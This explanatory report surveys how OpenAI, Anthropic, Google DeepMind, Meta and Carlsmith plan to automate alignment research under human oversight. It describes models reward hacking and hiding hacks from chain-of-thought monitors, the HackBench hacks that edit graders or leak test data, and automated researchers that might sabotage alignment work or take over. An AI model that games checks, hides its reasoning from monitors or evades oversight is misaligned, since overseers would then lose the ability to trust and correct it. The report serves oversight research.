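OpenAI thinks AI is already useful for well-defined research and will be able to do much more by 2028. Heaven reports that Pachocki doesn't expect systems to be as smart as people in every way by then, and doesn't think they need to be. But dangerous abilities have appeared before the full researcher. OpenAI had its intern and a model with possibly critical hacking skills within weeks of each other.

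OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, to judge whether the model can be trusted. The company tries not to train on whether that reasoning looks good, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki says this method is becoming less dependable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down. He hopes to combine the method with monitors that read the network's internal activity.

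In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The most serious alerts go to human teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it watches. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, but the human teams depend on AI to flag the activity they should review.

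OpenAI wants to work with its automated researcher on alignment and build a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe, for each more capable AI. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI admitted that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal that would require all developers to show adequate safeguards at successive capability thresholds. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how to pass.

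Kahn calls Pachocki's essay circular because its answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The passage Kahn quotes is about defending against other people's AI, and Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The criticism applies better to another part of the essay, where Pachocki writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalize, and that one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. People would want such a theory before trusting the more powerful AI. Until one exists, OpenAI has to rely on testing and monitoring, and on slowing down when those are inadequate.

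People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. A full handoff would give these decisions to AI systems, and OpenAI says it wants to keep people involved in them. Pachocki says the work ahead includes finding ways to do this, as well as building the automated researcher.

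## Anthropic: using Claude to align its successors

Anthropic published its plan in pieces over several years, whereas OpenAI launched its own with a named team and a deadline. The most detailed pieces of Anthropic's plan are one employee's opinions. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in 2023, considers how hard alignment might be. Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, later worked out a strategy for what the company calls "intermediate-difficulty" scenarios, in which alignment takes real effort but present methods can achieve it.

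### Making the AI do the homework

Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) sets out what Anthropic, or a company like it, would have to do for superhuman AI to go well. Bowman warned that nothing in it was a firm commitment, and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

The first of the list's three chapters is preparation. Its main technical goal is to align the earliest AI that could replace a person in any remote job, including AI research. Bowman thinks some remaining risk of misalignment is tolerable because nobody would trust this AI with the highest-stakes decisions, and people would probably catch bad behavior before it became a catastrophe. He also wants safeguards outside the model that would hold even if the model were trying to do harm.

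In the second chapter, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", the best models work at roughly the level of human experts and mostly succeed in ways people can follow, so they can do much of the research on aligning far smarter AI. The third chapter begins when models are broadly superhuman, and it lists no tasks. Bowman expects that by then either the big safety problems will be solved or it will be too late to recover from major errors.

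The model that does the homework only has to be aligned fairly well, but the homework has to be perfect. Before the second chapter ends, Bowman wants a complete solution either to the core problems of alignment or to something almost as hard, such as corrigibility. One reader objected at the time that he named no concrete research that might produce such a solution. Bowman could reply that finding it is the automated researchers' job. But then people must get a perfect solution out of an imperfectly aligned AI and recognize it, possibly in a hurry, since the second chapter could end abruptly if AI research speeds up enough.

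Bowman also ranks staying close to the frontier of AI capabilities, subject to safety constraints, at or near the top of the priorities for the first chapter. Bowman argues that safety researchers need access to the best models. That may well be right, though it is also a conclusion that an AI company would welcome.

### The bumpers strategy

*The Checklist* doesn't explain how to align a human-level AI researcher when nobody understands alignment very well. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay that Bowman again labeled as his own opinion, proposes doing it by trial and error. The title refers to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay argues that developers should expect their first attempt at alignment to fail and put most of their effort into noticing and correcting the failures.

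The developers first post-train a model with ordinary methods to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points they audit it in many ways at once. Some researchers look inside the network for signs of hidden goals, while others try to provoke bad behavior or talk to the model outside its usual role as an assistant. If an audit finds that the model quietly drops experimental results that make its own work look bad, training it to stop might only hide the problem, so the developers look for the cause. They read the training logs, test earlier saved versions, and perhaps find that an automatic grader had been rewarding tidy results. They then fix the grader, go back to a version from before the problem began, and train again.

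Once a version passes every audit, the developers start using it but keep monitoring it, and if a warning sign appears later, they go back to look for the cause. If they keep failing in the same way, they should change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks intractable. Anthropic had already gone through a small version of this process with Claude 3.7. It found reward hacking on coding tasks when it tested partly trained versions, and it changed the training, which reduced the reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

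Bowman doesn't think any single check is reliable enough, but he expects about half a dozen together, each built to a high standard, to catch any dangerous misalignment in an AI at around human level. To get past them all, a model would have to plan harm without any sign of it in its written reasoning or internal activity. It would also have to tell real opportunities to cause harm from staged ones, while people regularly spot-checked work that wasn't far beyond their own abilities. As part of this argument, Bowman assumed that models would not become much better at thinking without writing anything down, but Pachocki has since reported that OpenAI's models are doing so.

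Adding checks makes it less likely that a misaligned model will pass all of them. If six checks each missed a misaligned model half the time, and their misses were independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 tries. The misses may not be independent, though, since a model that can recognize a test might pass several at once. Repeated retraining also raises the chance that a misaligned model gets through. If twenty versions in a row were misaligned, the chance that at least one passed all six checks would be about 27 percent under the same assumptions, and the developers would keep that version because it passed. Bowman acknowledges this problem. He thinks developers with a full set of excellent checks could plausibly go around the loop thousands of times, but that even a handful of loops could be too many with only two or three checks.

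Like OpenAI's Superalignment team, Bowman wants researchers to test the checks on deliberately misaligned models. In his version, the people who build these models would have full knowledge of the checks. Even if the checks catch every one of these models, they could still miss the many kinds of misalignment that the researchers didn't think to build.

Real warning signs may also be ambiguous. Bowman says developers should react whenever well-informed experts come to think there is a non-negligible chance of severe misalignment, but he adds that how deeply to investigate depends partly on whether competitors are taking much greater risks. This is realistic but also a weakness, because developers will be under the most pressure to accept a doubtful result when the race is close.

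The bumpers most need to work on the first automated researchers, because all the later models depend on them. If those researchers are misaligned and Anthropic knows it, it loses the use of its best tools just when it needs them. If it doesn't know, they can sabotage the research meant to align their successors, and people may never notice or be able to undo the damage. Bowman also expects the bumpers to become unreliable soon afterward, because a model much better than people at reasoning about AI safety may get around the checks in ways no human tester imagined. He hopes that by then the automated researchers will have come up with something better.

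According to Bowman, these ideas had already shaped major parts of Anthropic's safety research when he published them. The company has since automated some of the work with tools such as Petri and A3.

### Claude's share of the work in mid-2026

In 2024 Bowman expected that Anthropic would probably not trust its models with full access to change its code without a breakthrough in verifying their alignment, so engineers' time would stay scarce. In the June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude's share of merged code had grown from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80 percent by May 2026. Engineers still direct Claude and review what it writes, so this isn't quite the access Bowman had in mind. Claude now also reviews every proposed change before anyone can merge it. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third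 of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This makes it a useful extra check on human engineers' work, but the check is less independent when Claude also wrote the code.

The eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as Anthropic admits. Thomas Kwa, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, has tried to work out what such a figure implies for research, though he speaks only for himself and some of his colleagues disagree. He points out that if the same amount of code still required as much other work as before, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their code output, however fast the coding became. An eightfold rise means that people have changed how they work, for instance by writing code they would once have done without, which may be less valuable.

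Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In Anthropic's two published experiments with teams of Claude agents doing alignment research, people likewise chose the problems and the scoring.

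Claude's judgment about what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic tested it on 129 research detours, showing models only the work up to the detour and asking what to do next. A Claude judge that could see how the session turned out then compared each suggestion with the researcher's actual move. It preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, the best model available in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent.

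This sample favors the model because Anthropic included only moments when the person had chosen badly. An equally good colleague, asked for a second opinion at those moments, would probably also have beaten the original choice more than half the time. At moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time, but that sample is biased against them. If good and bad choices were equally common, the 64 and 20 percent win rates would average roughly 42 percent, but nobody knows how common each is. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number alone, since both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that the models' judgment is improving, though more slowly than their ability to speed up code.

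Anthropic sketches three possible futures. In the first, AI progress stalls and today's abilities spread through the economy. Anthropic considers this unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still set the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks this is probably where things are heading. The third is full recursive self-improvement, in which people turn to overseeing and verifying what amounts to a laboratory run by AI.

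Anthropic says alignment in the third future is one of the things it is least certain about. Models might be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they can't find any. Alternatively, the rare misbehavior of today's models could compound as each generation builds the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. This is the opposite of the hope behind Christiano's basin of corrigibility, that errors shrink from one generation to the next. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build tools that show whether errors are shrinking or growing.

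### METR's assessment

Most of these figures are Anthropic's measurements of itself. METR (2026) had already reviewed one such self-assessment, the company's February risk report, and concluded in May 2026 that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence about the level of risk.

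Anthropic later gave METR much more information. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR took no payment. It concluded that Claude was probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

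The main public evidence of acceleration is a single index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do, or because its earlier scores were too low. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

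According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say when they relied on redacted material. This is far better than having only Anthropic's word, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust.

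The estimate also covers only how fast Claude's capabilities are improving. There is reason to doubt that alignment research has sped up by the same amount, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, while some of the most important alignment work, such as judging whether a model is safe, consists of fuzzy tasks.

### The acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to the abilities of its models, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive price. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, observed or expected by the company, so that one year brings as much as two would have brought before. AI must plausibly account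 for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would not be enough to meet the threshold.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration had not reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the private version, which METR read: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking the models had not.

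Anthropic's public position then changed quickly. On October 26 the company warned prospective shareholders that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. On November 9 it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It said it was not relying on its observations of current models.

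Acting on a forecast makes sense for a safety policy, because by the time benchmarks show that research has sped up, the faster research has already produced the models being tested. But a decision based on a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss.

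### What the company has promised

Bowman wrote in 2025 that models able to automate much of AI research were plausibly a couple of years away. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to replacing its whole research staff, but the company already relies heavily on Claude. Claude will probably be able to do a lot of alignment research before it can do all of it, but it is less clear whether it will be given the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Bowman's plan needs Claude to work on alignment while the business needs it to work on the next Claude.

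Bowman would rely on a model that had passed many independent checks, though he admits that developers wouldn't be very confident in what they were doing. Anthropic's stated plans put more weight on surveillance. At the threshold, the company intends to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders, whether people or models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments that use interpretability and adversarial testing, much as Bowman recommends. Some of the bumpers are company policy, but the idea that half a dozen of them will be enough is still Bowman's.

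The bumpers are meant to produce a trustworthy automated researcher at about human level. Such researchers are then supposed to develop whatever methods are needed to make their more capable successors safe. Anthropic doesn't claim to know whether this will work.

In Bowman's second chapter, people mainly have to understand the research well enough to trust their own assessment of its progress. That may be difficult. One employee quoted in the June essay described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic has also warned investors that, as Claude speeds up its work, the company may lose sight of some processes, which could then become hard for any group of people to understand and control.

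People are also supposed to be able to stop development. In 2024 Bowman wrote that Anthropic must be ready to pause new models for as long as it took to have adequate safeguards, even if that endangered the company. Anthropic's 2026 position is more conditional. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and this could be verified. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. METR was measuring Anthropic's acceleration in the same period. The bumpers strategy would require Anthropic to stop and rethink if the checks kept finding the same problem, whether or not its competitors stopped too.

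## Google DeepMind and Meta: AI-assisted oversight and joint research

Much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's planning is about how to get an AI system that can do alignment research. Google DeepMind's published plan is mostly about supervising AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) support automating alignment research where feasible, but as a way to speed up the work rather than as the primary aim. Two researchers at Meta go further, arguing that full automation is the wrong goal and that people and AI should do the research together.

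### Amplified oversight

Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight". It aims to let people judge an AI's output as well as they could if they understood every reason the AI had for producing it and could reflect on it without limit. People won't know those reasons by default, so DeepMind plans to use AI to reveal them.

Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check even one. A second AI, trained to find flaws, can point to a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether those lines defeat the contract's purpose. For a research report, the second AI might point to the line of code that leaves failed runs out of the average, and the person would still decide whether leaving them out was wrong.

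There is some evidence that this helps. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues cite, people caught more bugs in AI-written code when they had a model's critiques than when they worked alone. Critiques can also be wrong. Debate is meant to address this by letting another AI answer them, but early results were mixed. In one study, debate helped judges when the debaters were strong humans, but not when they were GPT-4. Today's models may do better. A harder problem is that a long argument may contain one false step that neither debater can find, and a safety assessment built from forty experiments could easily be such an argument.

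The developer then has to use the judgments to change how the model behaves, and can do this through reward modeling, the method that Leike and colleagues built on in 2018. Shah and colleagues think existing methods like this may be good enough, though written critiques could give the model more information than a score does.

Because the model may still behave badly on unfamiliar tasks, the developer searches for situations in which it fails, adds them to the training, and keeps training after release. In case this fails, Google DeepMind would also treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and watching it with layers of AI monitors, much as OpenAI does. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors may also be misaligned and deliberately fail to report what they detect.

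### The accidental penalty on written reasoning

Shah and colleagues also warned that a developer may not want to train a model on its monitor's verdicts, because the model could learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it. Google later ran into this problem by accident, when a penalty meant for shortcuts was also applied to a model's written reasoning during training (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

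*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results of a small training run from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The run did not produce a production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61 percent less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, that share stayed about the same.

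Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. If the 26 percent rise refers to the number of hacks, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning remained useful to a monitor after the mistake.

Google treats the run as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Sticking to this will sometimes be hard, because when an automated researcher writes that it plans to cheat, the obvious response is to train it not to write that. Reasoning may also become less informative even if no one penalizes it. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's ability to control its written reasoning. In October 2026,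 Cheng noted that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

### Acceleration and gradual progress

Shah and colleagues find it plausible that by 2030, AI will match the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore prefer safety methods that fit into current training and that a developer could put in place quickly. They also think AI might accelerate its own development, and they use a growth model from economics to explain when it would:

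(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort that goes into improving it. The constant θ sets the overall pace, β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. In the long run, each doubling of effort brings r = λ/β doublings of efficiency.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the research effort. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, so progress speeds up, whereas if r is 0.5, progress slows down. Shah and colleagues consider the evidence mixed but think r could plausibly be high enough for progress to speed up. People would then have very little time to notice and fix new problems, so AI would eventually have to speed up safety work as well.

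Google DeepMind's plan also relies on continuity, the assumption that AI's abilities won't jump far ahead without a large increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort. If this is right, developers can test their methods on each new model and prepare for the next few increases in scale, without needing a method that works for arbitrarily capable AI.

But the assumption puts no limit on how fast those inputs can grow. If AI agents do a year's worth of research in a month, the next model is no bigger a step than it would have been, but people have a month to test it instead of a year. Gradual progress therefore helps only if safety testing speeds up too. A plan that doesn't primarily aim at automated safety research could end up depending on it. Shah and colleagues' paper does not cover the possibility that automated researchers will develop future safety methods.

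In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* concluded that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, but that people remained involved and there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. A few weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two findings concern different companies and may not measure the same thing, but if both are right, Google has more time than Anthropic to build its oversight methods.

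### Meta's case for co-improvement

Weston and Foerster, of Meta's FAIR laboratory, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that self-improving AI is neither the fastest nor the safest way to superintelligence. They propose "co-improvement", in which developers would build AI specifically to do research with people, and both would get better at it.

Weston and Foerster argue that people and AI should find the next big advance sooner by working together, because they are currently good at different things. Past advances, such as the ImageNet collection of labeled pictures and the AlexNet model trained on it, took a lot of human effort and many dead ends. Weston and Foerster also point out that models got better at coding because companies worked hard on it. They want developers to make the same effort with research collaboration, by creating benchmarks and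 training data for skills such as finding a good problem or designing an experiment with a colleague.

They argue that co-improvement is safer because people who take part at every step have more chances to steer the research. An AI told to "solve AI" by itself might settle on a solution that ignores what people need. Under co-improvement, people and AI would work together on alignment methods and on the values and written principles that a model should follow.

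The argument about speed could stop holding. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and once a human partner mostly slows the work down, a company that wants speed has a reason to remove that partner. The case for accepting the delay would then rest on safety. Weston and Foerster want people always to be a necessary part of decisions, but they don't explain what would keep them necessary. They also expect successful co-improvement to end with a superintelligence that can improve itself. They mainly offer a better way of getting there, with more human influence over what the superintelligence becomes.

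### Human direction in building benchmarks

Weston and Foerster's paper had no experiments. Almost a year later, *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) tested how much people still add. The researchers asked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for AI research agents. This task is less clearly defined than raising a score, because the agent has to decide what is worth measuring and how to measure it.

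Each benchmark had ten tasks, and the agent revised it over ten rounds. In every round, Muse Spark and a weaker model, Muse Glimmer, tried to solve the tasks. Low scores could mean that the benchmark was hard or that the agent had made the tasks impossible, so Muse Spark also judged each version for validity, correctness, feasibility, usefulness and overall quality. The agent could build only on versions that passed. Two outside models, Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, served as a check that the tasks weren't hard only for Meta's models.

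In one condition the agent worked alone and chose its own subject. In another, a person gave it a single sentence about what to measure. In a third, a person wrote detailed instructions and selected the source material. One of the subjects was whether an author's reply to a peer reviewer really answers the criticism. The final versions gave these scores out of 100:

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
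|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose the subject) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

A single sentence of direction made almost no difference to the scores of two of the four models, while detailed direction made the benchmark much harder for all of them. A second benchmark tested whether an AI can avoid proposing research ideas that have already failed. Detailed direction made this one harder too, but Claude Opus 5 still scored 84.4, compared with 90.7 when the person gave only a sentence.

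Li and colleagues also tested giving advice partway through a run. A benchmark about bugs that quietly make a trained model worse had stalled after five rounds, with Muse Spark scoring above 92. They split the run in two and gave one copy three instructions: use jobs that take hours, include the complete original files, and test whether the fix works. Muse Spark finally scored 64.2 on the copy with the instructions and 88.1 on the other, while Nemotron scored 48.8 and 83.8.

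These are large effects from very few runs. The condition without human direction was a single run on a subject the agent chose, so some of the difference may come from the subject. The detailed condition combined instructions with selected sources, and nobody knows which mattered more. The AI judges were useful. For example, they caught answers that had leaked into files the solvers could read. But the same model built the benchmark, tried to solve it and judged its quality. Harder problems are also not necessarily more important. Li and colleagues call deciding which problems are meaningful "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate."

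### HackBench

People who work with research agents need to know when an agent has cheated, but reading everything it did is rarely practical. In HackBench, a benchmark Li and colleagues built to test AI monitors, the median transcript is over a million characters long. The median number of commands is 264, and the median number of commands that involve cheating is one.

The transcripts come from agents working on 13 machine learning tasks, including a version of the weak-to-strong problem that Anthropic gave its Claude agents. The agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it, so only 41 of the 169 transcripts contain hacks that arose naturally. Li and colleagues had a model insert a hack into each of the other 128 and change the later outputs to match. One kind of hack edits the grader so that it keeps the best run instead of the average. Another adds the test data to the training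 data. Two other models checked the inserted hacks, and people settled the models' disagreements.

A monitor reads the whole transcript and has to name the commands that cheat. Precision is the share of the commands it names that really are hacks, and recall is the share of the hacks that it names. For each transcript, Li and colleagues combined the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

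Claude Opus 5 did best among eight models, with an average precision of 70 percent, recall of 73 percent and F1 of 65 percent. Meta's Muse Wonder reached an F1 of 61 percent, and none of the others got above 53 percent.

Newer models may do better. The benchmark is also stricter than real oversight needs to be, because a monitor that names the wrong command could still prompt someone to investigate. But every transcript in it contains a hack, so it can't measure how often a monitor would raise false alarms. A research team would probably start ignoring a monitor that raised them every day.

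### Training with simulated people

Li and colleagues also tried to make agents better at working with people. Developers usually train coding agents on complete task descriptions, but real users leave things out, change their minds and complain when a fix doesn't work. Real conversations are scarce and hard to score, so the team simulated the users.

Li and colleagues used records of people working with coding agents to write user profiles, covering traits such as expertise, vagueness and how often the person pushes back. A language model, Kimi K2.6, then played these users. It took a programming problem that already had automatic tests and revealed the requirements over several messages, sometimes changing them or reporting a bug. The agent's final answer had to pass the original tests. They kept a conversation only if the model they wanted to train scored at most 40 percent and a stronger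 one scored at least 70 percent.

They trained a smaller and a larger version of the model Qwen3.5. On competitive programming problems presented as conversations, the smaller model's success rate rose from 23.0 to 43.2 percent, and the larger one's from 37.2 to 50.6 percent. When the models were trained on the same source problems without the conversations, the rates rose to only 36.7 and 38.0 percent. On 109 tasks based on real coding sessions, the smaller model improved from 6.0 to 20.6 percent and the larger one from 34.9 to 38.5 percent.

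The trained agents solved more of these 109 tasks but also needed more correction from the simulated user. An index of that correction rose from 3.78 to 6.58 for the smaller model and from 2.91 to 3.44 for the larger one. The automatic tests improved performance more than the realism of the simulated users did. The smaller model's average score across the benchmarks fell from 34.0 to 32.0 without the work on making the users realistic, and to 25.0 when an AI judge replaced the tests during data generation. Much of alignment research has no such tests, so the method may not transfer well to it.

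*Aligning Autoresearch* also covers how agents write. Li and colleagues trained agents to communicate better, using reinforcement learning with rubrics, or scoring guides, that they had aligned with human experts. Clear reports are easier to check, but unless the rubric rewards admitting what went wrong, this training risks favoring research that merely looks good, as Leike's critics pointed out.

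### What people would still do

Amplified oversight begins once there is an output to judge, so it doesn't determine who should choose the research problems. Weston and Foerster want people and AI to choose them together. The benchmark study supports keeping people involved at this stage, provided they do more than name a topic. Writing detailed instructions and selecting sources takes an expert's time, and alignment has few experts.

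Under amplified oversight, AI could supply all the research ideas, as long as people can evaluate them with its help. Weston and Foerster want people to brainstorm with the AI and help design the experiments. The benchmark study can't show how much human ideas are worth by themselves, because the detailed instructions covered both what to measure and how. Anthropic's August 2026 experiment tested human-chosen research directions more directly, on problems that already had a score.

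There is less disagreement about running experiments. Weston and Foerster call for people and AI to run them together, but in the Meta study the agent wrote and ran the code, and people at most advised it between rounds. Google DeepMind would restrict and monitor an agent doing such work.

Both approaches keep people involved in judging results. Shah and colleagues would let people delegate more of that judgment as they come to trust the AI, and leave open what form human involvement should take. People could gradually end up deferring to the AI. A reviewer who sees only the flaws an AI critic points out is unlikely to catch one the critic missed. A researcher who helped choose the problem and design the experiment has their own expectations about the result and may notice when it looks wrong. This is probably the best reason to apply co-improvement to alignment research, even where it slows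 the work.

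## Carlsmith's case for using AI while it is useful but not yet too dangerous

Every plan described so far needs a period in which AI can do useful alignment research and people can still stop it from doing serious harm. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith described this period and argued that it may be the best time to slow AI development. In a second essay that year, he examined how automating alignment research could fail even if the period exists.

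### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith uses a simple model with two levels of capability: that of the best AI a developer has built, and that of the best AI it could build safely. People may lose control when the first level rises above the second. Three "security factors" help prevent this:

- Safety progress raises the level of AI that the developer can build safely, for instance through a training method that makes models more honest.
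- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold off on more capable AI when safety requires it.

In the capabilities feedback loop, AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps even more. In the safety feedback loop, people use AI they can safely control to strengthen the security factors, which lets them safely use more capable AI for the same purpose. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it. Restraint also limits safety research, because a developer that stops building more capable AI leaves its safety researchers with the AI they already have.

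The model treats capability as a single number and covers one developer at a time. A critic in the comments pointed out that each developer has its own two levels, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. The best AI a company could safely build if it did everything right may also be far more capable than what a real company could safely build. Carlsmith replied that he had considered more complicated models and chosen a simple one.

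### The window

The useful period begins when AI is strong enough to transform safety work, if people can get it to do that work. It ends when AI could overpower humanity despite efforts to stop it. Carlsmith calls the range in between a "sweet spot".

Suppose an AI can do a month of good interpretability research in a day, on computers it can't break out of. That AI is inside the window. Another AI with the same research ability but much better hacking skills might be outside it until people fixed the security flaws it could exploit. The upper end of the window therefore depends on people's defenses as well as the AI's abilities.

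There may be no such window, if any AI good enough to transform safety work could already take over. A commenter on the second essay guessed that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith thought this was possible but not the most likely case. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. According to a 2024 statement that Carlsmith quotes, they think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence and should first find ways to become smarter. That would probably require a long pause in AI development.

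The window could also be too short to use. Suppose AI would have taken two years to pass through it at the pace of progress before October 2025. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast, they would pass through it in about a year.

Carlsmith calls what lies beyond this window the "spicy zone", where AI could overpower people and they rely on it to choose not to. AI could still do safety research there, but only if people had already learned enough about shaping its motives.

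### When to slow down

Carlsmith argues that if people can slow AI development only for a limited time, they may do best to slow it during the window when AI can transform alignment research but is not yet too dangerous. A year's pause during the window gives human researchers an extra year, as an earlier pause would, but it also gives them a year of work from that AI. If they wait until after the window, they have to do the research with AI that could overpower them.

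Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. Early slowdowns might make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have practiced coordinating. People also have good reason to distrust a developer that races toward dangerous AI while promising to slow down at the last moment. The temptation to keep going will be especially strong during the window, since an AI that can transform safety research can probably speed up capabilities research too.

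A developer can slow down alone by using up its lead. A developer whose nearest competitor is three months behind can spend about three months on safety without losing first place. To slow down for longer, it must either fall behind or persuade others to slow down too. Carlsmith uses an example to dispute the common assumption that persuasion is hopeless because each side gains by racing whatever the other does. The example appears in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay he wrote while working at Anthropic but not on its behalf.

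Suppose two countries, A and B, can each choose whether to race to build superintelligence. A believes the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if A wins the race, 60 percent if B wins, and 10 percent if neither country races. If B is racing, A has a strong reason to race too. If B holds back, A would add 40 percentage points to the risk by racing, and winning may not be worth that. If B sees things the same way, each country should race only if it expects the other to. A credible promise to slow down could then make a large difference. It would make less difference if one country didn't believe in the risk, because that country would race anyway.

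### Judging the research

An AI that can do good alignment research and isn't scheming may still fail to produce it if people can't recognize good work. In that case, Carlsmith expects training to encourage reward hacking or sycophancy, meaning work that appeals to the reviewers' biases. The reviewers may also not know how to interpret the AI's work.

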